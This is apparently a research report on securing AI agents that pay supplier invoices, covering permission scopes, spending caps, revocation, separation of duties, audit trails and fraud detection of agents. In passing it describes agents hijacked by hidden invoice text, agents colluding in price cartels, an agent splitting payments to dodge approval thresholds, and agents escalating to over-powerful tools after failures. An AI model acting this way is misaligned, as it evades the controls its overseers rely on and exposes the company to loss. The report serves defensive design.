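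The limited token had already brought the result to zero, so adding DPoP or an outside policy engine couldn't improve it. DPoP is designed to stop the use of stolen tokens, and it passed separate tests of that. Hagverdiyev's team had written the correct permissions for every task by hand. The experiment therefore shows that narrow permissions work when somebody knows what they should be, and working that out is the difficult part with an agent.

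### Passing authority on

When one agent gives work to another, the second should receive no more authority than the first had. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope as four sets: permitted resources R, permitted action types A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations of actions X. Two scopes combine like this:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The combined scope keeps only the permissions found in both scopes, but every prohibition found in either. Suppose the supplier-payment agent may read invoices and edit supplier records, and it passes a job to a records agent that may edit supplier records and contracts. For that job, the records agent can edit only supplier records. An agent further down the chain can add restrictions but can't remove any.

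Software can enforce this only if it can tell which of two permissions is narrower. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that the answer depends on the field. If one company's system has a permission called "verify supplier" and another's has "read account history", somebody has to decide how they compare before the software can narrow one to the other. Token exchange, the finished OAuth standard that can put two names in a token, lets a server issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to.

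The rule also sets only an upper limit, so an agent may pass on all of its authority even when the job needs very little. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training a main agent to be more selective. In one case, the agent had to judge a reported boundary change from satellite images, survey data and legal documents. After training, it gave each of its three helpers only the tools and folders that helper's part required, and still completed the task.

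### Limits at machine speed

The Coalition's sample rule limits each payment to 5,000 but doesn't limit the total. A limit like this suits someone who enters payments by hand. A dishonest clerk making one £5,000 payment every ten minutes could send £15,000 in half an hour.

Suppose instead that a hijacked agent makes two payments a minute, each for £5,000, and the company takes 30 minutes to stop it. The agent can send 2 × 30 × £5,000 = £300,000 without breaking the limit. A cumulative cap of £20,000 would stop it after four payments. In general:

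maximum loss = the smaller of the total cap and (payments per minute × limit per payment × minutes until payments stop)

| Limit per payment | Total cap | Time until payments stop | Maximum loss at two payments a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | None | 30 minutes | £300,000 |
| £2,500 | None | 30 minutes | £150,000 |
| £5,000 | None | 3 minutes | £30,000 |
| £5,000 | £20,000 | 30 minutes | £20,000 |

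An agent that pays quickly can lose as much through many small payments as through one large one, so the total cap and the time it takes to stop the agent matter far more than the limit on a single payment. A £5,000 limit would have blocked the £48,000 payment, but the criminal could have sent ten invoices for £4,800 each, and the agent could have paid them all in five minutes. With the £20,000 total cap, four would have gone through before the payment service refused the fifth.

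A total cap can also block legitimate payments, since a company may owe more than £20,000 in a week. The company could apply the low cap only to bank accounts added or changed in the past month, and a higher one to established suppliers. The payment service should keep the total, because the company can't rely on a hijacked agent to do so. All copies of the agent should share one cap, since ten copies with separate £20,000 caps could lose £200,000.

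### Revoking access

The time until payments stop includes the time it takes to notice the problem, decide to act and get every service to reject the agent's token. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they still accept a token after the company has revoked it. If a fresh token lasts an hour and the payment service never checks for revocation, the agent in the example could send £600,000 even if the company noticed the problem at once. With a five-minute token, it could send at most £50,000. The payment service could instead check with a central server before each payment that the token is still valid.

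Revocation also has to reach agents further down the chain. The Coalition recommends that revoking a delegation invalidate every delegation that came from it. This gets complicated when agents share helpers. If a verification agent works for both the finance manager and the purchasing manager, revoking the finance manager's delegation shouldn't interrupt the purchasing manager's work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that keeps a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent chain of authorization to it remains valid.

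*When Does Authorization End?* (2026) points out that changing future permissions doesn't stop actions that a system has already authorized. If an agent has submitted 20 payments for the bank to process that evening, they stay in the queue even if the company promptly cancels the agent's token, so the company has to cancel the payments too.

### Permissions that combine

Administrators usually approve permissions one at a time, but an agent can combine them. The Coalition gives the example of a support agent with access to customer records, a knowledge base and email. Each permission is reasonable for the agent's job, but together they let it gather sensitive records and email them outside the company.

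Joining data from two systems can also reveal something that neither contains. Suppose a private clinic treats the company's staff and sends invoices that list treatments by employee number. The payment agent can read these invoices because it pays them, and it can read the staff directory, which links numbers to names, because it sometimes has to find out who ordered something. If the manager asks why the clinic's bill has risen, the agent could join the two and produce a list of colleagues and their treatments. No individual request would look wrong, though nobody approved access to staff medical information.

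Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that a series of authorized steps can have a result that nobody considered when approving them. This can also happen across several agents. In the OpenID Foundation's example, one agent has access to email and another has access to finance, so anyone who can impersonate both agents has access to email and finance.

A company can forbid dangerous combinations of capabilities, as Meta's Rule of Two does, but broad bans block a lot of legitimate work. Noyan tested bans on pairs of permissions at a fictional company with six departments. One ban stopped an agent from sending web requests if it could also read uploaded files. Every department's role included reading uploaded files, so every role lost web requests. This blocked 28 of the data department's 90 legitimate tasks, although none of them needed both permissions. Noyan therefore recommends applying such bans only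 when an agent tries to use the second permission, but did not test this.

Taking away an agent's access to the staff directory doesn't remove the names it has already read. Parkinson and colleagues propose that a revoked permission should still count towards forbidden combinations until the session ends and the software has discarded the agent's working text. They acknowledge that this approach can't track information the agent has already passed to someone else.

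### When the plan changes

Checking an agent's authority at the start of a job covers only the plan it has then. At 9:00, the payment agent plans to pay the packaging supplier's invoice from existing records. The payment fails at 9:10, and at 9:14 the agent edits the supplier's bank details. If the system checked the agent's authority only at 9:00, it did not check whether paying an invoice justified changing the supplier's bank details.

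*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that they chose unnecessarily powerful tools much more often after a tool had failed. This is a good reason to check permissions again after an error, when the agent is most likely to try something its principal did not expect.

A permission can also outlast the step that justified it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a second file for one part of its work. A fixed list of permissions may leave that file available for the whole run. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access for that part and withdraws it afterwards. A company could let the payment agent read the warehouse system while it checks a delivery, then remove that access before the agent pays.

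The facts behind a permission can change too. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) notes that a system may permit a call based on outdated evidence. If a colleague cancels the packaging order at 9:05, the agent still has a valid token to pay for it at 9:14, so the payment service needs to check both the order and the token just before it sends the money.

### Working out permissions from the task

If permissions have to fit each task, a person or a program has to choose them. Noyan tested two AI models on 100 tasks. Each model read a task description and chose which of 15 permissions the task needed. One was Claude Haiku 4.5, which received a few examples, and the other was RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model that Noyan trained for the purpose.

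| Model | Tasks with an unnecessary permission | Tasks missing a necessary permission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

An unnecessary permission lets an attacker do more, while a missing one stops the task or makes the agent ask a person for help. Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they need and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that are needed) of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

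Even so, the method removed far more excess access than roles alone did. Compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, role limits removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by how dangerous each permission was. Adding RoBERTa-large raised this to 84.4%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because they also count the removal of permissions that the task needed.

Some of the errors occurred because the permissions were too coarse. A quarter of the unnecessary permissions were for reading databases, where the same permission covered harmless and sensitive data. Noyan expects finer permissions to help more than a better model would. The method also depends on the task description being trustworthy, because an attacker who can change it can get the model to grant more permissions.

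*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used 120 tasks in which a model had to decide which files an agent could read, change or run. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026), leading models both withheld necessary access and granted unnecessary access on these tasks. Making a model stricter or more generous wouldn't fix this, because it would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

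PAuth derives permission for specific operations from the user's request. A request such as "pay £4,800 to the packaging supplier" states the amount and payee, but "pay this week's approved invoices" requires the agent to look them up. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which describes tests of PAuth, recommends that the agent do this before submitting the task, because otherwise PAuth will ask the user for permission during the work. If the agent takes the amount from a false invoice, PAuth will still limit permission to a specific payment, but the amount will be wrong.

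Tu and Tu instead trained a small model to avoid using more authority than it needed. On 500 tasks not used in training, the share of runs in which it used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and it also completed more tasks. But the tasks were mostly synthetic, and in an outside test without instructions about privilege, the trained model did no better than the original. Tu and Tu recommend combining the training with permission checks, since the training can't guarantee anything.

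### More freedom where mistakes can be undone

Every restriction risks blocking something useful. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company security policies and found that the policies' effect on performance and cost depended on the model. A company therefore has to test its own agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring blocked attacks along with wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users.

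Parkinson and colleagues propose a flexible arrangement. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, within limits its owner has set, for a short time and from a limited budget. Powerful permissions cost more, and so do those that bring the agent closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the fraction of such a combination that the agent already has, the cost is multiplied by:

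s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three restricted properties and 3 with two. The system refuses the third whatever the budget. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses when it plans, so it can choose a route that uses less or give back access it no longer needs. Nobody has tested the proposal yet. It would also be awkward for the payment agent, whose job involves all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. If the company forbids that combination, it has to divide the work between separate sessions, however little of the budget each permission uses.

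A simpler approach is to give an agent more freedom where people can undo its mistakes. The payment agent could sort invoices, match them to orders and draft payments with few restrictions, because a wrong draft is easy to delete. The Coalition reserves human approval and other extra checks for irreversible or high-impact actions. This also reduces the number of requests people have to approve.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on what follows it. A company can restore a supplier's old bank details, but that doesn't recover money already sent to the new account. Reading data doesn't change a database, but once the agent has emailed a list of staff treatments, nobody can take it back. Slowing an action down can sometimes make it easier to undo. If a company holds payments to newly changed accounts for two days, the agent can prepare them without waiting for anyone, and the company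 has time to phone the supplier and cancel any fraudulent payment.

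## Do approvals and separation of duties still work when agents do the work?

Holding a payment for two days prevents a loss only if someone checks it in that time. Companies know a lot about checking payments because their own staff make mistakes and sometimes steal. Most of their checks rely on separation of duties, which works when the people involved make different mistakes and would hesitate to conspire. A company that assigns those duties to separate agents can't assume that either condition holds.

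### How companies check their own staff

*Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) gives the example of a purchase split among four people. One requests the goods, another places the order, a third receives the delivery and a fourth authorises the payment. A clerk who invents a purchase has to fool the other three or persuade them to join in.

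The split also produces separate records, so the accounts department can compare the order, the warehouse's receipt and the invoice before it pays. Accountants call this a three-way match. Suppose the company ordered 4,000 boxes at £12 each. If the warehouse recorded 4,000 boxes and the invoice is for £48,000, all three agree. If the warehouse recorded only 3,000, someone has to find out why before the company pays. The match catches inflated bills and goods that never arrived, which access rules can't detect.

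Companies add approval thresholds, so a clerk can release small payments but larger ones need a manager's approval. In reconciliation, someone who doesn't make payments compares the books with outside records. Internal auditors, who work outside the department they examine, sample past transactions and test whether the other controls work.

These controls would have had very different effects on the £48,000 payment:

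| Control | Would it have caught the payment? |
|---|---|
| Different people change bank details and release payments | Yes, if the first one phoned the supplier before making the change |
| Three-way match | No, because the order, receipt and invoice all agreed |
| Approval threshold | Only if the approver noticed the new bank account |
| Reconciliation with the bank statement | Probably not, because the bank and the books both show £48,000 going out |
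| Reconciliation with the supplier's own statement | Yes, but only after the money had gone |
| Internal audit | Perhaps beforehand, by noticing that one agent could both change bank details and pay |

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, suggest that small and medium-sized companies let an agent match invoices with orders and receipts and report the exceptions. They describe a "prepare-and-approve" pattern, in which the agent drafts a record or payment and a person confirms it. In a more independent pattern, the agent completes narrowly defined standard cases and passes on everything else. They advise against starting with autonomous high-value payments. The paper recommends a cautious order of steps but, as a position paper without new data, offers no evidence of how well they work.

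Comparing three numbers doesn't require a language model. The agent is more useful for reading the numbers on a badly scanned invoice or finding the email that explains a missing pallet.

### The Clark–Wilson model

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned these practices into rules for computers in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that computer security had concentrated on secrecy, which armed forces needed, and neglected integrity, the correctness of records, which businesses needed most.

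Clark and Wilson call the records a company relies on, such as its ledger and supplier records, constrained data. Data that nobody has checked yet, such as an incoming invoice, are unconstrained. Only approved programs may change constrained data, and each must carry out a well-formed transaction, which either takes the records from one valid state to another or leaves them unchanged. Double-entry bookkeeping is the standard example. A payment reduces both the bank balance and the debt to the supplier, and if one entry fails, the program cancels the other.

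Clark–Wilson permissions link a user, a program and a set of data. An ordinary access list might let a clerk change the ledger, whereas under Clark–Wilson she may change it only by running the payment program.

The model has nine rules. The computer enforces the first four, and people have to certify that the system meets the other five.

| Rule | For supplier payments |
|---|---|
| Users change constrained data only through approved programs | The agent can't write to the supplier database or contact the bank directly |
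| Users run only the programs they have permission to run | The agent may run "propose payment" but not "change bank details" |
| The system authenticates every user | The agent has its own identity and credential |
| Only a security officer changes permissions | Neither the agent nor the finance manager can extend the agent's access |
| Checks confirm that constrained data match the real world | Staff compare the ledger with statements from the bank and suppliers |
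| Approved programs keep the records valid | Testers have confirmed that the payment program can't record half a payment |
| Permissions keep duties separate | Nobody who can change bank details can also release payments |
| Every operation leaves a log entry | The log covers payments, changes and refusals |
| Programs validate unconstrained data or reject them | The program rejects a proposal with an unknown order number |

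Katzke and Ruthberg's report explains that moving checks from people into software makes sense because software, unlike people, is highly predictable. An agent is software, but it lacks that predictability. Nobody can certify that it will always leave the ledger in a valid state, so it can't serve as one of Clark and Wilson's approved programs and has to take the place of a user. Its output then counts as unconstrained data and should be trusted no more than the supplier's invoice.

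### The agent proposes and a fixed program pays

A company can apply this by putting a conventional program between the agent and the bank:

1. The agent reads the invoice and submits a proposal with a supplier reference, invoice number, order number and amount. The form has no field for a bank account.
2. The program gets the order from the purchasing system and the receipt from the warehouse system, and compares both with the proposal.
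3. It checks that the company hasn't already paid this invoice.
4. It takes the account number from the supplier record. If the number changed recently, it holds the payment for a person to check.
5. Above a threshold, it asks for approval from someone who neither placed the order nor changed the bank details.
6. It records the payment in the ledger and the log and puts it in the bank's queue. If any of these steps fails, it cancels the others.

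Changing a supplier's bank details is a separate transaction. The agent may propose a change, but a member of the purchasing team has to phone the supplier on a number from an old contract and then enter the new account.

Together, the missing account field and the phone call protect against all four possible causes of the £48,000 loss, so the company doesn't have to know which one it faces.

The program still depends on the records it compares. If a warehouse worker confirms a delivery that never came, the three documents will match. Services such as cleaning or legal advice leave nothing to count, so someone has to confirm that the supplier did the work. Anyone who can edit the program can remove its checks. Katzke and Ruthberg's report says the programmer of such a system shouldn't be able to use it in live operation. By the same reasoning, a coding agent that maintains the company's software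 shouldn't be able to change the payment program without review.

The company also loses some of the convenience it wanted from an agent. A strict program stops legitimate invoices whenever a delivery comes in two parts or a price has risen. The agent can save a person reading time by collecting the delivery notes and emails and suggesting an explanation, but the person still has to decide whether to approve the invoice.

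### Two agents with two duties

A second agent could decide instead of a person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend separate roles for agents, such as an orchestrator that plans, a reader that gathers information and an actuator that acts. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve actions with high stakes.

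Their procurement scenario shows why separate roles are useful. The compromised agent both approved purchases and communicated with suppliers, and other agents gradually came to rely on its outputs without checking them. If the roles had been split, an attacker who took over one agent would have gained only part of that access. But splitting the roles doesn't ensure that a second agent will notice the first one's mistakes.

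Suppose 50 of 10,000 invoices are false. The first agent catches 45 of them and misses 5. A second agent then checks every invoice the first one accepted. The number of false invoices the company pays is:

false invoices × share the first agent misses × share of those that the second agent also misses

| Second agent | Share of the first agent's misses that it also misses | False invoices paid |
|---|---|---|
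| Makes its mistakes independently | 10% | 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Has some of the same weaknesses | 60% | 50 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 3 |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes | 100% | 50 × 0.1 × 1 = 5 |

With independent mistakes, the company pays one false invoice in every 20,000 it receives. With the 60% overlap, it pays six.

Testing each agent on its own wouldn't reveal the difference, because both agents could score 90% in each of the first two rows. The second agent could miss 5 of the 50 false invoices in both rows. In the first row, its misses overlap with the first agent's only by chance, while in the second row, the first agent also missed 3 of those 5.

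### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found strong overlap between the errors of different models in two public collections of test results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second, roughly double the baseline rates or more. Models with shared characteristics agreed more often, and one pair of related Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so a company that buys the two best models may get less independence than it expects.

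These percentages can't replace the 60% in the invoice calculation because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A checker only accepts or rejects an invoice, so two agents that are both wrong about it always agree. The company needs to know how often the second agent is wrong when the first one is.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to that. When the 15 models in this test of legal questions answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. Even if each model had got half the questions wrong, with independent errors all 15 would have been wrong together on only about one question in 33,000. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

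A company could use a veto instead of a vote, so that one objection stops a payment. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one model was right, which suggests that a veto would catch more false invoices than a majority vote would. But it would also stop more genuine ones. If 15 checkers each independently rejected 1% of genuine invoices by mistake, the company would have to review about 14% of all genuine invoices.

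Neither study tested agents on invoices. A company can measure how much two agents' misses overlap by mixing a few hundred false invoices into old ones and counting how many the first agent misses, and how many of those the second agent misses too.

Two checks are independent only if they fail for different reasons. Using models from different developers may help a little, but giving the checks different evidence should help more. If the second agent reads only the first agent's summary, it can't notice what the summary leaves out, and if both read the same doctored invoice, text hidden in it can mislead both. A matching program that ignores the invoice's wording, or a person who phones the supplier, is a better check on an agent than a second agent is. The six agencies also advise confirming critical details against several sources, which seems more valuable than their suggestion to let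 redundant agents check each other.

Different people also have to manage the two agents. If one administrator writes the instructions for both, a single careless or dishonest edit can affect both duties. The agents might also cooperate without an administrator's help, as agents did when they formed price cartels in Andon Labs' simulations.

### Splitting payments to avoid approval

Approval thresholds, like limits on single payments, give people a reason to split payments. If a manager has to approve anything above £10,000, someone can spend £48,000 without her approval by submitting five invoices for £9,600 each. Honest buyers sometimes split orders too, to avoid waiting for a signature.

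An agent could learn the same trick without an attacker. Suppose its instructions stress paying on time, and its notes from earlier runs show that payments above £10,000 often wait several days. Splitting them into smaller payments would help it pay on time but defeat the purpose of the threshold. If several copies of the agent share the work, each might pay one part, and no copy's log would show the whole amount.

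The payment program should therefore apply the threshold to totals. It can add up everything sent to one supplier, on one order or to one bank account over 30 days, and request approval when the next payment would take any of these totals above £10,000. The first £9,600 payment would still go out, but the second would wait for approval. Grouping by bank account matters because a criminal can invent several suppliers that all use the same account. An approval threshold differs from a spending cap, which refuses further payments even if a manager would approve them.

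Approval rules based on totals also catch a lot of ordinary business. Payments to a supplier that charges £3,000 a week would need approval in the fourth week of every period. The manager could approve the expected amount for the year in advance. Otherwise, she will soon have a long list of requests that she has every reason to approve with little checking.

### Approval fatigue

According to NIST, an agent that asks for permission too often trains its users to click "allow" to keep the work moving. The record then shows that someone approved the action, although nobody really considered it. NIST compares this approval habit to a well-known attack on logins. Many companies ask employees to confirm each login on their phones, and a thief who already has the password can send repeated requests until the employee taps "yes" to make them stop.

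The manager will find it hard to keep reading carefully, because there are many payments and nearly all of them are genuine. If the agent makes 400 payments a week and she spends two minutes on each, she needs more than 13 hours. At ten seconds each she finishes in just over an hour, but she can't have compared the documents. In the earlier example, the first agent has already removed 45 of the 50 false invoices, which leaves 5 among 9,955, so a manager who caught all 5 would still approve 99.95% of the invoices she saw.

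A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. This also applies to people who approve coding agents' requests to run commands or change files, since most of those requests may be harmless. A company can test whether an approver is paying attention by planting some requests that she should refuse and counting how many she refuses.

One remedy is to approve a plan in advance. NIST mentions work by AI developers on "flight plans", approved lists of what an agent is about to do. On Thursday morning, the payment agent could submit one list of suppliers, invoices and amounts for the manager to approve, and the payment program would refuse any payment that isn't on it. This suits a design like CaMeL, in which the plan exists before any model reads hostile text. It is less suitable when the agent has to read the invoices to find out what to do, and a manager can approve a list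 of 400 payments without checking it as easily as 400 separate requests.

Another remedy is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. The six agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. If the manager had to review only new bank accounts and unusually large payments, the 400 requests might shrink to 12, and she would have time to make phone calls.

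If the agent writes the payment description that the manager sees, a mistaken or deceptive agent will get approval for something other than what it does. The payment program should instead build the approval screen from the company's records and show the old account, the new account, who changed the account and when. It should treat silence as a refusal. An out-of-office message must not release a payment either, because in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra often took an automatic reply as permission.

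### Customer checks at a lender

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents in live use at a US consumer credit provider. The agents do the identity checks on applicants that the law requires of lenders. Before the agents were introduced, staff and a rules-based system handled about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days.

In the new system, one agent coordinates several others that verify identity documents, fetch credit bureau data, look up which policies apply and decide whether an applicant needs extra checks. The coordinating agent then recommends passing, referring or rejecting the applicant and gives its reasons. About four in five cases finish the same day. The rest go to human reviewers, who finish them within a week.

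The speed is impressive, but Guda and colleagues built the system they describe, the lender's records are confidential, and they don't report how often the decisions were wrong. The four-in-five figure also leaves out the roughly one in nine applicants who couldn't start the process because they didn't have both a working phone number and a working email address. With them included, about 71% of applicants got a same-day result.

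The most serious failure involved no attacker. The compliance team had dropped an extra check for applicants with credit scores above a certain level, but the agents kept applying it because a person had not yet signed off on the new policy. Internal auditors found the problem. The system's own monitoring did not detect it because each decision followed the policy that the agents had.

Guda and colleagues say in one account that the sign-off step caused the delay, and in another that the company added it only afterwards, as part of the repair. Either way, human approval that protects a system from bad documents can also keep good ones out of use. They suggest sending affected cases to a person while a newer policy awaits approval.

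The second failure was that the system logged its tool calls without recording which applicant's case each call belonged to. An auditor couldn't trace a rejection back to the documents and policies that had led to it. This was also a legal problem, because US lenders have to give rejected applicants the actual reasons. The old process had gaps too, since human reviewers left unstructured notes in several systems.

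Banks that want to use such agents get little specific help from their supervisors. In April 2026, the US banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk, which covers how banks should test and oversee the models they use. According to Guda and colleagues, the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves both to banks' general risk management. Banks remain responsible for what their agents do, but they have to work out for themselves which tests are enough.

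### What an audit trail must contain

The lender fixed its logs by attaching a case number to every tool call. To do this, it had to change every tool to accept the number and pass it on, then retest them all. That is a good reason to settle the format of the audit trail before building the tools.

For the £48,000 payment, a usable audit trail would contain at least the following:

| Entry | Example | Question it answers |
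|---|---|---|
| Case number on every step | Invoice case 20711 | Which log entries belong to this payment? |
| Principal, agent and run | Finance manager, supplier-payment agent, Thursday's run | Who gave the instruction, and which agent acted? |
| Sources the agent read | Copies of the invoice, emails and order | Where did the account number come from? |
| Tool calls, including refused and failed ones | Payment failed at 09:10, bank details changed at 09:14 | What led up to the change? |
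| Versions in force | Model, instructions and payment policy | Had someone changed the rules? |
| Approvals | The approver's name, the time and what her screen showed | What did she agree to? |
| Outcome and reasons | £48,000 sent, matched to the order | Why did the company pay? |

With these entries, an investigator could usually tell the causes apart. The saved invoice would contain the hidden text, or an attachment would contain the misread number. If the agent had taken a shortcut, the entries would show a failed payment followed by a search for similar company names. If the clerk had given the instruction, it would be recorded under his name. If a thief had used the token, the database would have received requests that don't match anything in the agent's run.

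To protect logs from agents, the six agencies advise denying agents write access and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. They also warn that agents' logs can be very long and repetitive, so a company needs short, readable entries for tool calls as well as the full text.

Guda and colleagues propose checking the log before a decision takes effect. Every log entry in a case gets a consecutive number, so a missing entry leaves a gap. The software tries to reconstruct the decision from the case number alone. It looks for the tools used, an approved and current policy, evidence that personal data was removed before the case reached the model, and the reasons for the outcome. If anything is missing, the case goes to a person. Guda and colleagues prove that this check passes exactly those cases that meet their rules, if every tool call and model call goes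 through the logging system, permissions and policies are labelled correctly, and nobody can rewrite the log. A script that bypasses the logging system and contacts the bank directly would escape the check.

They also acknowledge that a case can pass and still be wrong. If the purchasing team had entered the criminal's account without phoning the supplier, the £48,000 payment would have had a complete audit trail. So internal auditors still have to pick some finished payments and ask the suppliers whether the money arrived.

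## Can fraud detection tell a customer's agent from a criminal's bot?

After the company's own checks, its bank still has to decide whether to carry out the payment. The bank hasn't seen the invoice, the order or the agent's log, so it judges the payment by how the request arrived and how well it fits the customer's past payments. Online shops judge orders similarly. Both base their idea of a normal customer on how people behave, and an honest agent does many things that would suggest a thief or a bot in a person's session.

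### How banks and shops score a customer

A fraud score estimates how likely a session or payment is to be fraudulent. A model calculates the score from patterns in past honest and fraudulent cases. An order with a low score goes through, but if the score is high, the shop may ask for a code from the customer's phone, hold the order for a person to check, or refuse it.

Part of the score comes from the device. A script on the shop's page collects details such as screen size, fonts and browser version, which together form a device fingerprint that can identify a returning laptop without a cookie. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar technique for encrypted connections. A browser opens such a connection by listing the encryption methods it supports. The list varies from program to program, so it may expose a simple script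 that identifies itself as Chrome. The network address also shows roughly where the device is, and the shop can compare that with the delivery address.

Fraud detection also uses behaviour. Signifyd, which sells fraud protection to shops, describes models that learn how long customers take to decide, where they hesitate and how often they retry a payment. Other systems measure typing rhythm and pointer movement. Purchase history can outweigh all of this, since another order to an address the customer has used twenty times is probably not fraud. The speed of payment attempts matters too, because a criminal with a list of stolen card numbers will try many of them within minutes.

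Many sites also test for bots directly. A CAPTCHA sets a task that is easy for people and used to be hard for software, although some newer versions show no puzzle and examine pointer movements and cookies instead. A proof-of-work test makes the visitor's computer solve a calculation. This takes very little computing power for one shopper but a great deal for someone running millions of automated visits.

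According to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), the security industry built its detection systems to check whether a visitor is human. At a checkout, that used to be a reasonable substitute for checking whether the visitor was honest, because few honest customers used software to shop for them.

### What an agent does to the signals

FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* points out that typing and pointer signals exist only while a person is using a device. If an agent orders through a direct connection between programs, the shop has no typing to measure. If the agent uses the shop's website, the shop can measure its behaviour, but it looks like a bot's.

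| Signal | What happens when an honest agent does the shopping | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, pointer movement, hesitation | Missing on a direct connection; unlike a person's on a website | Vanishes or reverses |
| Speed | The agent may fill in a long form in seconds | Reverses |
| Location | A cloud agent connects from a data centre, an agent on the customer's laptop from her home | Reverses or survives |
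| Device fingerprint | A cloud agent shows its provider's machine, a local agent usually the customer's own | Vanishes or survives |
| Bot tests | Some honest agents pass and others fail | Loses most of its value |
| Purchase history, email address, delivery address | Unchanged, if the shop knows which customer the agent serves | Survives |
| History of the account receiving the money | Unchanged | Survives |

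Companies that sell fraud detection disagree about how many of the usual signals remain when an agent does the shopping. SEON's *Why Agentic Checkout Moves Retail Fraud Detection Back to the Identity Layer* says most survive, including device history and network address. Riskified's *Agentic commerce means detecting fraud with less data* says device and connection signals will vanish or become generic. Both companies have products to promote, but asking where the agent runs resolves much of the disagreement. A shop can still recognise a regular customer's laptop if her agent runs on it, but not if the agent runs on a server that thousands of customers share.

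The payment method also affects what data is available for detecting fraud. E-Commerce Times describes a case where an agent pays with a one-time token and the shop has only the delivery address to check. Ravelin, another seller of fraud detection, notes that setting up Visa's token for agents involves collecting data about the customer's device.

In the case of the £48,000 payment, the bank would still have its most useful signal, which is that the company had never paid this account before. However, the same signal appears when a payee has genuinely changed banks.

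### Recognising agents in experiments

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether websites can recognise agents. In one, Fayolle and colleagues built nine websites with different defences, including CAPTCHAs, proof-of-work and free tools from Cloudflare, a company that protects a large share of the world's websites. They sent six AI agents and older kinds of bot to the sites, and counted a visit as successful if the bot filled in and submitted a short form. Some of the agents got past every defence.

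But the researchers could tell all six agents from people, and from one another, by combining details of the network connection, the request and the browser. Tools meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot. The comparison with people is limited because the data for ordinary visitors came from the researchers' own machines.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used a broader human sample, although all 56 participants were students at one university. On a test website, the students and seven AI agents booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. The agents, which included ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, did 1,000 runs each.

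The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while people's pointers moved across the page. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields without typing. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when it reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Manus typed with about 1.4 milliseconds between keys, far faster than any person can type.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which agent was browsing or recognise that it was a person. They scored it with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The classifier scored only 0.82 using browser details alone, mainly because three of the agents could have identical fingerprints, and 0.999 using behaviour. On a task it hadn't seen in training, it scored as low as 0.63 using behaviour alone, but at least 0.93 using behaviour and browser details together. The combined classifier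 needed about a minute of browsing to reach its best accuracy.

Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Manus was also the only one that identified itself, which is probably why it was blocked.

A shop can therefore often recognise today's agents, at least until their developers add human-like typing and pointer movements. But recognising the agent doesn't tell the shop whether the customer is honest. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) attributes web traffic to particular agents, but a thief and an honest customer can both use Comet, and their sessions may look identical.

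### A worked example of false alarms

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. As an illustration, suppose a shop has 1,000,000 sessions, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest sessions. It would flag 900 fraudulent sessions and 9,990 honest ones.

- Correct alerts: 1,000 × 90% = 900
- False alerts: 999,000 × 1% = 9,990
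- Share of alerts that are right: 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) = about 8%

Now suppose that 20,000 of the honest sessions come from agents, and the detector flags 60% of them because they paste text and move too fast. That adds 12,000 false alerts. The detector still flags 9,790 of the 979,000 honest human sessions, so the share of alerts that are correct falls to 900 ÷ 22,690, or about 4%. Agents make up only 2% of sessions but cause more than half of the alerts.

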